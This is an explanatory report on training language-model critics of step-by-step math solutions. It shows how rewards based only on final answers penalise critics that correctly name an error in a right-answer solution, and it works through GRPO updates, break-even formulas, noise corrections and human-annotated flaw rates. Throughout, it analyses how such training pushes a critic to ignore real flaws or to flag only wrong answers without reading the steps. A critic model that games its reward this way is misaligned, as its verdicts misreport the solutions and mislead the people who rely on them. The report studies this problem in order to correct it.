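# When a math critic is penalised for finding a real error in a solution with the right answer

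## How a correct criticism comes to be marked wrong

In research on mathematical reasoning, a critic is a language model that reads a problem and a step-by-step solution, writes an assessment of the steps and gives a final verdict. The verdict is either "no error" or the number of the first wrong step, though some systems ask only for "correct" or "incorrect". Developers commonly train critics by rewarding verdicts that match a label on the solution, and the easiest label to produce depends only on whether the final answer is right. If a solution contains a real mistake but still reaches the right answer, this method labels it "correct", so a critic that finds the mistake gets no reward and one that misses it gets the full reward.

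This matters most for people who want help checking work whose answer they cannot look up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding faults without a reference solution is crucial in this setting. These people have only the critic's reading of the steps, and the faulty labels penalise the critic for reading them accurately.

### What a critic produces

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give a small example of the problem. A solution computes x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the final answer, 5, is right. To put this in numbered steps, suppose the problem is to find |x| when 3x − 7 = 8, and the solution runs as follows:

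1. Add 7 to both sides, which gives 3x = 15.
2. Divide both sides by 3, which gives x = −5.
3. The absolute value of −5 is 5, so the answer is 5.

A competent critic accepts step 1, points out that 15 divided by 3 is 5 and not −5, and gives step 2 as the first error. Step 3 is valid arithmetic on a false value. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. The task is to find only the earliest error, because once a solution has gone wrong, people can reasonably disagree about whether a later step is "correct". An error can be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity.

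The critic in *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes each step of a solution in turn, writes a passage about it, and judges whether the step is correct. It stops at the first step it judges wrong and returns that step's number.

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution without writing a critique. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) predicts after each step the probability that the step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution. In the example above, a good PRM would give step 1 a high score and step 2 a low one without explaining why, whereas a critic gives a reason that a person can check. Such critiques can help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found the intended flaws in misleading answers 45% of the time with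 model-written critiques, and 27% of the time without them. Much of the literature uses the word "verifier" for critics, PRMs and the simple programs that compare a final answer with an answer key.

### Two kinds of label

A solution's outcome label is "correct" if and only if its final answer matches the reference answer. A step label records either whether a particular step is sound or which step is the first unsound one. In the example, the final answer of 5 matches the reference answer, so the outcome label is "correct", but the step label is "first error at step 2".

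Researchers have used outcome labels to train judges of mathematical work since at least 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem in a collection of grade-school word problems, labelled each solution solely by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. The second model gave a probability and wrote no critique. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, so the labels mark them as correct. Later papers often call these solutions "false positives", though "flawed right-answer solutions" is more descriptive.

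Developers have kept using outcome labels mainly because they cost less than step labels. Lightman and colleagues could produce outcome labels without people because a program could check the answer to every problem in their dataset. They found no simple way to automate step labels, so they relied on human labelers, who judged about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. Harder mathematics makes step labeling slower and less certain. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematical training, assigned at least three to each solution, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed.

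*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which, at each step, a model attempts 128 problems eight times each and a rule-based program labels all 1,024 solutions. No person reads any of them. The same procedure works for any problem with a reference answer, and there are large public collections of such problems.

### From label to reward

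Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs with a number called the reward and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A verdict-agreement reward is 1 when the critic's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Developers can use this reward with either kind of label. *RL Tango* (2025), for example, uses outcome labels, while Yang and colleagues use step labels.

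A common algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It judges each output against others that the model produced for the same input. Applied to a critic, one round of training goes like this:

1. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.
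3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the critique's advantage.
4. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and critiques with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two critiques of the x = −5 solution are scored against its outcome label, which is "correct". The first critique names step 2 as the first error, which disagrees with the label, so its reward is 0. The second approves all three steps and concludes "no error", which agrees with the label, so its reward is 1. With a step label, the first critique would get 1 and the second 0.

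How strongly a correct critique is penalised depends on the rest of its group. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques, of which two correctly name step 2 and six accept the solution. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each accepting critique therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about +0.58, and each correct critique gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole text of a critique, so the remark that 15 divided by 3 is 5 becomes less likely along with the verdict it supports. If all eight critiques accept the solution, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the critic gets no correction from this solution for the error it missed.

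The reward also does not depend on the reasons in the critique. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) points out that binary accuracy rewards in general supervise only the decision, and that a model can earn them by guessing or by following superficial patterns. Shao and colleagues describe the corresponding fault in judging proofs, where a model can predict the right score for a flawed proof while inventing problems that the proof does not have. In the example, a critique that objects to step 1, which is sound, receives the same 0 as one that correctly objects to step 2. If the final answer had been wrong, both would have received 1, because an outcome label does not indicate where the error is.

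### The four cases

The answer may be right or wrong, and the reasoning may be sound or flawed, which gives four cases. The table shows the verdict-agreement reward for each case under outcome labels.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Outcome label | True label | Reward for flagging an error | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Correct | No error | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Flawed | Correct | Error | 0 | 1 |
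| Wrong | Flawed | Incorrect | Error | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, according to the key | Sound | Incorrect | No error | 1 | 0 |

The outcome label matches the true label when the answer and the reasoning are both right or both wrong, and the reward then favours the correct verdict. The main conflict arises when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed, as in the x = −5 solution. Across the four problem sets of ProcessBench, between 3.5% and 51.8% of the solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning.

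A flawed solution can reach the right answer in several ways besides a sign error that the absolute value removes. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. Another solver assumes without justification that a triangle is equilateral, in a problem where the equilateral triangle does have the largest area. A third checks a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for every n. In other solutions, the correct value appears after some confused steps, with no derivation.

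These examples vary in seriousness, and someone who cares only about the final answer may not object to any of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, treats this as the designer's choice, and counts a right answer from flawed steps as a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. The designer can choose either way for a model that only has to produce answers, but not for a critic whose task is to find the first wrong step, because that task already defines the x = −5 solution as faulty.

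The conflict can also affect critics that learn from written examples instead of rewards. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) describes a dataset of step-by-step critiques of solutions, written by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. When a solution had the right answer, the researchers kept the critique only if it approved every step. They recognised that an objection could mean either flawed reasoning or a mistake by GPT-4o, and their rule removed the critique in both cases. The rule would therefore remove a correct criticism of the x = −5 solution from the training data and keep a critique that overlooked the error as an example to imitate.

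### Sound reasoning with a "wrong" answer

The last row of the table should be empty, because valid steps from a correctly understood problem cannot lead to a false answer. In practice, some answer keys contain mistakes, and some matching programs reject correct answers written differently from the key. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), the key writes an interval with "+∞" and the solution writes it with "∞". If the program rejects that solution, a critic that rightly accepts it scores 0 and one that invents an error scores 1.

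How often a sound solution is marked "incorrect" depends on how the answers are compared. Zheng and colleagues used a large language model for this and found that fewer than 1% of cases combined a wrong answer with reasoning that the experts judged sound. They discarded these cases, most of which were Olympiad-level problems. Programs that match answers by fixed rules do considerably worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they rejected 14% of correct responses on average. A critic that learns from such a program's labels may therefore be trained on a fair number of sound solutions marked "incorrect".

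Better answer keys and more tolerant matching can reduce this second problem, but not the first. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based programs have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, which means that the answers they accept are almost always right. They would correctly accept the answer in the x = −5 solution. Even a perfect matching program with a perfect key would label that solution "correct", and the critic that named step 2 would still earn 0.

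## What the wrong labels reward, worked out from the reward rule

A critic earns 0 for naming the error in the x = −5 solution, but it earns 1 for flagging errors that lead to wrong answers. What it learns depends on whether reporting errors raises its average reward. That depends on the mix of solutions and on what the critic can work out about the answer.

The optimal-verdict rule, the break-even formula and the numerical examples below are this report's own calculations from the definition of the verdict-agreement reward, except for formulas and figures credited to a named paper. They describe the behaviour that earns the most reward, which a training run may not reach.

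### The verdict that earns the most

Let w be the probability that a solution's final answer is wrong, given everything the critic has read and worked out. Flagging means naming any step as the first error. Under an outcome label, flagging earns 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so it earns w on average. Accepting earns 1 − w on average. Flagging therefore earns more on average only when the answer is more likely wrong than right (w > 1/2).

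Under this rule, the quality of the reasoning matters only as evidence about whether the answer is right. If a critic finds the error in step 2 of the x = −5 solution but also determines that the answer of 5 is right, it has w = 0 and earns the most by accepting. Conversely, if a critic finds no fault in any step but its own calculation gives a different answer, it may earn more by flagging a step at random.

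With a step label, the critic's expected reward for naming step k is the probability that the first error is at step k, whether or not the final answer is right. Its expected reward for accepting the solution is the probability that the solution has no error.

### When the critic cannot tell whether the answer is right

Consider a critic that finds every flaw but has no other clue about the answer. Let a be the share of training solutions with right answers, and p the flaw rate among them. Assume that every wrong-answer solution contains a flaw, and that the flaws look alike whether or not the answer survives them. Out of all solutions, a share 1 − a is flawed with a wrong answer, and a share ap is flawed with a right answer. Once the critic has found a flaw, the probability that the answer is wrong is

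P(answer wrong given a flaw) = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + ap).

This is above one half when 1 − a is greater than ap, which means that flagging pays only while

a < 1 / (1 + p).

In ProcessBench's expert annotations, the flaw rate is 18.8% for competition problems from MATH and 51.8% for Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The break-even value of a is about 84% for MATH and 66% for Omni-MATH. The table gives the probability that the answer is wrong when the critic has found a flaw.

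| Share of right answers (a) | p = 18.8% | p = 51.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 45% |
| 80% | 57% | 33% |
| 90% | 37% | 18% |
| 95% | 22% | 9% |

At a = 90% and p = 18.8%, flagging a real flaw earns an average reward of 0.37, and accepting the solution earns 0.63. A critic that accepts every solution without reading it would average 0.90 over the whole training set. A critic that flags every flawed solution and accepts every sound one would average 1 − ap, or 0.83.

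The counts in ProcessBench correspond to the first row because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Their MATH set contains 500 solutions with wrong answers and 94 flawed solutions with right answers. The outcome label would agree with a flag on 500 of these 594 solutions, or 84%. For Omni-MATH, it would agree on 500 of 759, or 66%.

Training data need not have that balance. If a developer trains a critic on a solver's attempts without rebalancing them, a is the solver's success rate, and it rises as the solver improves. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on rewards from a rule-based answer checker. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 83.1% to 88.7%. At a flaw rate of 18.8%, the break-even point is 84%,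 so a critic trained on this model's solutions would start below it and end above it. The comparison is rough because the flaw rate comes from other, older solvers and may be different for this one. Harder problems also tend to raise p and lower a, so a weak solver's attempts at Olympiad problems could stay below the 66% threshold.

The formula favours flagging in one respect, because it assumes that the critic never objects to a sound solution. If the critic instead detects 80% of flawed solutions, whatever their answer, and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones, the break-even point at p = 18.8% falls from 84% to about 81%, because some of the solutions it flags are now sound ones with right answers.

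Balancing the training set solves this problem only for flaws taken together. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a flawed solution has a wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + p), which is above one half for any p below 100%, so flagging flaws earns more reward on average than ignoring them. But some kinds of flaw rarely affect the answer, and a critic can learn which. Suppose that in a balanced set a missing justification is the only flaw in 10% of right-answer solutions and in 4% of wrong-answer ones. When the critic finds such a gap and nothing else, the answer is wrong with probability 4/14, or about 29%. The critic therefore earns more reward by not flagging such gaps, even if it still flags miscalculations.

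### When the critic can solve the problem

Balancing stops working once the critic can find the answer. A critic that always solves the problem correctly can compare its answer with the solution's, so w is either 0 or 1. Flagging an error then lowers the critic's reward on every flawed solution with the right answer, however many such solutions the training set contains. The table compares the average reward of three policies under outcome labels, with p = 18.8%.

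| Policy | Formula | a = 50% | a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every flawed solution, accept every sound one | 1 − ap | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Accept every solution | a | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Flag exactly the solutions with wrong answers | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The policy in the last row gets the maximum reward without reading any of the steps. A critic that judges every step correctly and reports what it finds gets exactly ap less, where ap is the share of solutions in the training set that have the right answer but contain an error.

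Most critics fall between the two extremes, solving some problems and missing others. Let c be the probability that the critic's comparison classifies the solution's answer correctly, and assume that c is the same for right and wrong answers and does not depend on the flaw. When the critic finds a flaw but its own answer matches the solution's, the odds that the answer is wrong are

(1 − a)/a × (1 − c)/c × 1/p.

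On a balanced set the first factor is 1, so flagging earns more than accepting only while c, the comparison accuracy, is below 1/(1 + p). This is the earlier break-even formula with c in place of a. At p = 18.8%, a critic whose comparison is right 90% of the time puts the chance that the answer is wrong at 37%, so it earns more by accepting the flawed solution. The incentive to report the flaw disappears once comparison accuracy reaches about 84%, or 66% if p is 51.8%. On a set with 70% right answers and p = 18.8%, it disappears at about 70%.

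The assumption of equal accuracy probably makes these thresholds too high. A false match requires the critic and the solver to reach the same wrong answer, and independent mistakes often lead to different answers. A match is then stronger evidence that the answer is right, so the reward favours accepting flawed solutions at a lower level of critic skill. Shared mistakes would have the opposite effect.

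The incentive to report flaws therefore weakens as the critic gets better at mathematics. It could survive on problems the critic cannot solve, which are often the ones where people most need help. On a balanced set of such problems, a visible flaw is still the critic's best evidence that an answer is wrong. But on problems the critic can solve, training rewards it for ignoring flaws when the solution's answer matches its own, and we can't tell from the reward rule alone how far that habit carries over to harder problems.

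### One training update

Training moves a critic towards the verdict that earns the most reward through many small updates, and the arithmetic of one GRPO update shows the direction. If three of eight critiques of a flawed solution with the right answer flag the error and the other five accept the solution, the mean reward is 0.625.

For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the size of the group and k is the number of outputs that earned 1. Here it is √15/8, or about 0.484. The advantages are

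- for each flag, (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29
- for each acceptance, (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77.

The exact values depend on the convention a program uses to compute the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) lists among the influences on the estimate. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G changes the values to about −1.21 and +0.72, but the signs stay the same.

A simplified critic with one adjustable number, the log-odds that it flags this solution, shows the effect of these advantages. The log-odds start at −0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 3/8, or 37.5%. The gradient averaged over the eight critiques is −0.484, so an update with a step size of 1 lowers the log-odds to −0.99 and the probability of a flag to about 27%. Two more such updates lower the probability to about 14%. A real critic has billions of parameters and takes much smaller steps, so the example shows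 the direction of the change but not its speed.

The penalty on each remaining flag grows as flags become rare. *ViRA* (2026) shows that a single low-scoring sample in a group of N gets an advantage of −√(N − 1), which is about −2.65 for one flag among eight critiques. This happens because the advantage calculation divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division enlarges the advantages when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. When the probability of a flag has fallen to 14%, about 30% of groups of eight contain no flag, and those groups produce no update.

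A flawed solution with a wrong answer produces the mirror image. If three of eight critiques flag it, each flag gets +1.29 and each acceptance −0.77. If the critic cannot tell the two sorts of solution apart, their updates act on the same tendency and partly cancel. The net push towards flagging is proportional to 1 − 2q, where q is the mislabelled share of flawed solutions:

q = ap / ((1 − a) + ap).

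Training makes the critic more likely to report flaws while q is below one half, which is again the condition a < 1/(1 + p). With p = 18.8% and a = 90%, q is about 63%, so training makes the critic less likely to report the flaws it finds. If the critic can tell which flawed solutions have right answers, the updates no longer cancel, and it learns to accept those solutions and flag the other flawed ones.

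### Corrections for noisy rewards

A developer could estimate q from an annotated sample of solutions, and might then be able to correct the reward by arithmetic without relabelling the whole training set. Cai and colleagues derive two such corrections for training solvers, the models that write solutions, when the program that checks their answers makes mistakes. They model the checker as flipping the true reward at random, so that a wrong response earns 1 with probability ρ₀ and a right response earns 0 with probability ρ₁.

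The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

Cai and colleagues use ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2 in their main simulation. At these rates, an observed 1 becomes about 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.14. A right response gets the higher value 80% of the time and the lower value 20% of the time, which averages to 1. A wrong response gets the higher value 10% of the time and the lower value 90% of the time, which averages to 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel over many responses.

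This requires both error rates, and the corrected rewards vary widely when 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is small. The forward correction avoids the division and requires only ρ₁. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by ρ₁ if the observed reward is 1 and by ρ₁ − 1 if it is 0. With the same rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average to 0 for right responses and to −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training pushes down only the wrong responses, which is enough to move the solver in the right direction. In experiments where Cai and colleagues flipped solvers' rewards at random, both corrections improved on uncorrected training.

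Applied to a critic's labels, the backward correction works as follows. Let z be 1 if the outcome label marks a solution as flawed, meaning that its answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let e be the rate at which sound solutions get the label "flawed". The corrected label is

(z − e) / (1 − e − q).

Flagging now earns the corrected label, and accepting earns 1 minus the corrected label. Such cases were rare in the annotations for ProcessBench, which supports setting e near 0. The corrected label is then z/(1 − q). With p = 18.8% and a = 90%, the rewards are:

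| Solution | Corrected label | Reward for flagging | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, flawed | 2.69 | 2.69 | −1.69 |
| Right answer, flawed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right answer, sound | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correction scales up the rewards for solutions with wrong answers and leaves the others unchanged. A critic still earns 1 for accepting a flawed solution with a right answer and 0 for finding its error. A small positive e makes this slightly worse. At e = 3%, accepting the solution earns about 1.09 and flagging the error earns about −0.09.

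The correction works for a critic that cannot determine whether the answer is right. When such a critic finds a flaw, flagging it has a 37% chance of earning 2.69 and a 63% chance of earning 0, which averages to 1, while accepting the solution averages to 0. The correction therefore fully restores the incentive to flag flaws, which balancing the data would also have improved. It does nothing for a critic that can solve the problem, because that critic can predict which of the two rewards flagging will earn.

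The forward correction fails in the same way. For a critic, ρ₁ is the share of its correct verdicts that the outcome label marks as wrong. On a flawed solution with the right answer, the weight is ρ₁ − 1 for a critique that flags the error and ρ₁ for one that accepts the solution, so training still makes the accurate critique less likely.

### Why random noise is the wrong model

Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every response of a given true class, and that a flip is independent of how the model came to write the response. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can violate this, and show that doing so leaves a bias in the update. The violation is severe for a critic, because whether the label on a flawed solution is wrong depends entirely on the final answer, which the critic can read and often check.

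*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect of random reward flips on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The expected update is the noise-free update multiplied by one minus the sum of the two flip rates. With rates of 10% and 20%, the factor is 0.7, so the solver's expected update is weaker but still points in the right direction. On a flawed solution with the right answer, the critic always earns 0 for an accurate verdict and 1 for an inaccurate one. Both flip rates are then 100%, so the factor is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the update has its full strength but points in the wrong direction.

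El Mansouri and colleagues assume that the factor is positive. Their theory lets the flip rates vary by input, but in their experiments they use one pair of rates for all inputs and leave finer estimates to future work. If a developer put the true rates for each solution into the correction formula, it would swap 0 and 1 on flawed right-answer solutions and give the proper reward. But to know those rates, the developer would need to know which right-answer solutions are flawed, which the outcome labels don't show.

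Cai and colleagues' practical method for estimating ρ₁ does not supply this information either. It sends a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to TinyV, a small language model that looks for right answers among them. For a critic's training data, that would help to measure e, the rate of sound solutions marked as flawed. But a flawed solution with a right answer never enters the sample, because the checker has correctly accepted its answer.

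Cai and colleagues also tested their corrections on noise that breaks their own assumption. Both corrections still helped, but the test included no group of responses in which the reward was reversed. The chance of wrongly rejecting a right response was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the chance of accepting a wrong one was 20% throughout. Even in the worst format, the factor was 1 − 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.35, so the reward still favoured right responses.

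*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses noise that is closer to the critic's situation in one way. A single decision can corrupt the rewards of a whole group of responses, much as all critiques of a solution share one label. But that decision is random, while the final answer determines the error in a critic's label.

Ordinary GRPO also cancels the backward correction for critiques of a wrong-answer solution. *ViRA* proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. The correction only rescales and shifts these rewards, from 1 and 0 to 2.69 and −1.69, so it has no effect even for the critic it could have helped. Two papers point out the same cancellation for solvers. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value, and Cai and colleagues divide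 by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead. With either change, the larger rewards for wrong-answer solutions would affect the advantages, but the reward for accepting a flawed right-answer solution would stay positive.

Other weights fail for the same reason. Suppose the reward depends only on the verdict and the outcome label, whatever values the developer chooses. A flawed solution with the right answer has the same label as a sound one, so each verdict earns the same reward on both. If accepting earns more, a critic that can tell the answer is right does best to accept both and ignore any errors. If flagging earns more, it does best to flag both, including the sound one. The developer needs information about the steps to reward the critic for telling them apart.

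## How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning: counts by human annotators

The conflict between outcome labels and accurate criticism grows with p, the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning, and with a, the share of solutions that reach the right answer. A developer can calculate a from the outcome labels, but people have to read the solutions to find p. In published counts, p ranges from about 3% to just over 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in problem difficulty, and much of the rest probably comes from differences in what the annotators counted as an error.

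### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made an early count of right answers with flawed reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. For each of ten resulting systems, annotators read solutions to 200 problems that the system had answered correctly. They saw a reference solution and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

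The share of right answers that rested on flawed reasoning ranged from 3.4% to 19.8%. The highest rate came from a model trained only on whether its final answers were right, when its most common answer across 96 attempts was used. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions had a rate of 11.4% when its answer was chosen the same way. When a reward model chose among the imitating model's attempts instead, the rate fell to 4.4% with a reward model trained on outcome labels and 3.5% with one trained on step labels.

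These rates are averages over two annotators, who often disagreed. Where the average was 19.8%, both annotators found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. Where it was 3.4%, they never both found an error in the same solution.

In one result from these experiments that favours outcome labels, reward models trained on them agreed more closely with step labels than with the outcome labels themselves. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset, and the break-even formula may explain why. At p = 11.4%, a solution with a visible flaw is more likely to have a wrong answer than a right one as long as fewer than about 90% of the answers are right. The imitating model got only 78% right even with voting. A reward model that couldn't solve the problems itself would therefore have predicted the outcome labels best by giving flawed steps low scores.

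### Harder problems in ProcessBench

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier. The problems came from GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts marked each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth expert and then, if needed, a fifth marked it too, until three gave the same result. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

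The table gives their counts, then two figures calculated from them: q, the share of flawed solutions that are mislabelled, and the average reward that a perfect step-checking critic would earn under outcome labels.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | Flawed among them | Flaw rate (p) | All flawed solutions | Mislabelled share (q) | Reward of a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
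| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 207 | 3% | 98.3% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 594 | 16% | 90.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 661 | 24% | 83.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 759 | 34% | 74.1% |

Outcome labels would almost never penalise a perfect critic on grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH they would penalise it for finding real errors in 259 of 1,000 solutions.

The last two columns depend on ProcessBench's even split between right and wrong answers. If a solver with the same flaw rates got 90% of its answers right, the mislabelled share would be 24% on GSM8K, 63% on MATH, 74% on OlympiadBench and 82% on Omni-MATH, and the perfect critic's reward on Omni-MATH would drop to 53%. If the solver got only 20% of the Omni-MATH problems right, the mislabelled share there would fall to 11% and the reward would rise to 90%.

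The flaw rate does not depend on this balance, because it covers only solutions with right answers. It could depend on which solvers wrote them, but Zheng and colleagues found no solver with a notably higher rate than the others. They also found that every solver's rate was higher on harder problems.

The discarded solutions add further uncertainty. The 30% discard rate covers solutions with right and wrong answers together. If the rate was the same for right-answer MATH solutions, the flaw rate among all those the experts read would be between 13%, if none of the discarded solutions was flawed, and 43%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably above the published 18.8%, because three votes for "no error" were enough to keep a sound solution, while a solution was labelled as flawed only if three experts agreed on the step where the error began. A solution could therefore go unlabelled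 even if all five experts saw an error in it.

### Solvers trained with reinforcement learning

The models in ProcessBench predate the reasoning models that developers now train with reinforcement learning on final answers. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two of these reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems that ask for a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different experts.

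The solvers gave 117 right answers, and the annotators found the reasoning sound in 58 of them. The flaw rate was therefore 50.4%. It was 46% for preliminary rounds of the China Mathematical Olympiad and 42% for problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection of problems and solutions that developers use as training data. All 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad had flawed reasoning. (In their introduction, Guo and colleagues give 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning. Their table gives 57.7% as the sound share among right answers, and the other counts in it fit that reading.)

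They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The kinds of error they recorded include miscalculation, guessing, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities. An Olympiad solution that finds the right value but proves only half of what the problem requires fails this standard, even if it contains no false statements.

Mang and colleagues counted flaws in solutions from a much smaller solver, with 4 billion parameters. They trained one version on final answers and another on scores from problem-specific marking schemes. Human annotators found flaws in 304 of the 859 right-answer solutions they labelled across both versions, or 35%. The rate was 38% for the version trained on answers and 33% for the other. It was 14% on MATH, 41% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 45% on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions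 and 53% on OlympiadBench. The MATH rate is slightly below ProcessBench's rate for MATH, while the OlympiadBench rate is well above ProcessBench's rate for OlympiadBench. Two careful counts on problems from the same source can therefore differ by 20 percentage points when the solvers and annotation rules differ.

### Six kinds of flawed right-answer solution

Mang and colleagues also sorted the flaws in the answer-trained version's solutions into six categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read the solutions and drafted the initial categories. Four annotators then checked each case, setting aside problems beyond their expertise, and could propose further categories.

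| Type | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The solver divides by x without checking that x is not 0, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number, as in striking the sixes out of 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The solver checks a few cases and declares a true rule proved | 21 |
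| Miracle steps | The right expression appears after invalid or disconnected steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The solver assumes something unproved that holds in this problem | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | A real error does not affect the quantity asked for, as in the x = −5 solution | 15 |

Only 15 of the 131 cases are like the x = −5 solution, where a plainly false value doesn't affect the final answer. In 73 cases (preconditions, overgeneralisation and assumptions), the solver left out a check or proof, but everything they wrote may be true.

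To investigate where the right answers came from in solutions with miracle steps, the researchers had the solver answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. The researchers take this as a sign that the solver partly relies on answers memorised from its training data, though they call the evidence correlational.

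Larger models made similar errors. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from the small solver had rested on flawed reasoning. They asked four leading models of 2025 each question once and had people read the solutions. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 4 rested on flawed reasoning. The counts were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, whose very short solutions were hard to assess. On one question about four points on a line, all the models overlooked that the points could lie in different orders. The researchers chose these questions because they tend to produce flawed solutions, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

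### Frontier models of 2026

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted false steps in more recent models' solutions, though in physics. They built their dataset to test how seeing the reference answer changes a critic's verdict. It contains 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept only text questions that require multi-step reasoning and an exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

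Of the models' 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. Another 83 solutions had wrong answers. Under the outcome label, 24 of the 107 flawed solutions (22%) would therefore count as correct, and a perfect step-checking critic would score 89.9%. Unlike the ProcessBench figures, these reflect the solvers' actual success rate of 65%, because nobody balanced the sample.

Most of the 24 errors did little damage. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by their part in the solution:

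- 8 occurred in an exploratory branch, or the solver repaired them before the conclusion
- 7 were in side claims that the answer did not depend on
- 7 were numerical or algebraic errors that left the requested answer unchanged
- 2 broke the argument for the answer.

In one of the last two cases, the question asked which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute, and in which direction. The solver justified "down" by arguing that an amplitude falls, but the property was a resonance frequency, which the added mass also lowers. In the other, the solver had to count the values below 14 in a spectrum. It wrongly concluded that two of them were identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was still right because both are below 14.

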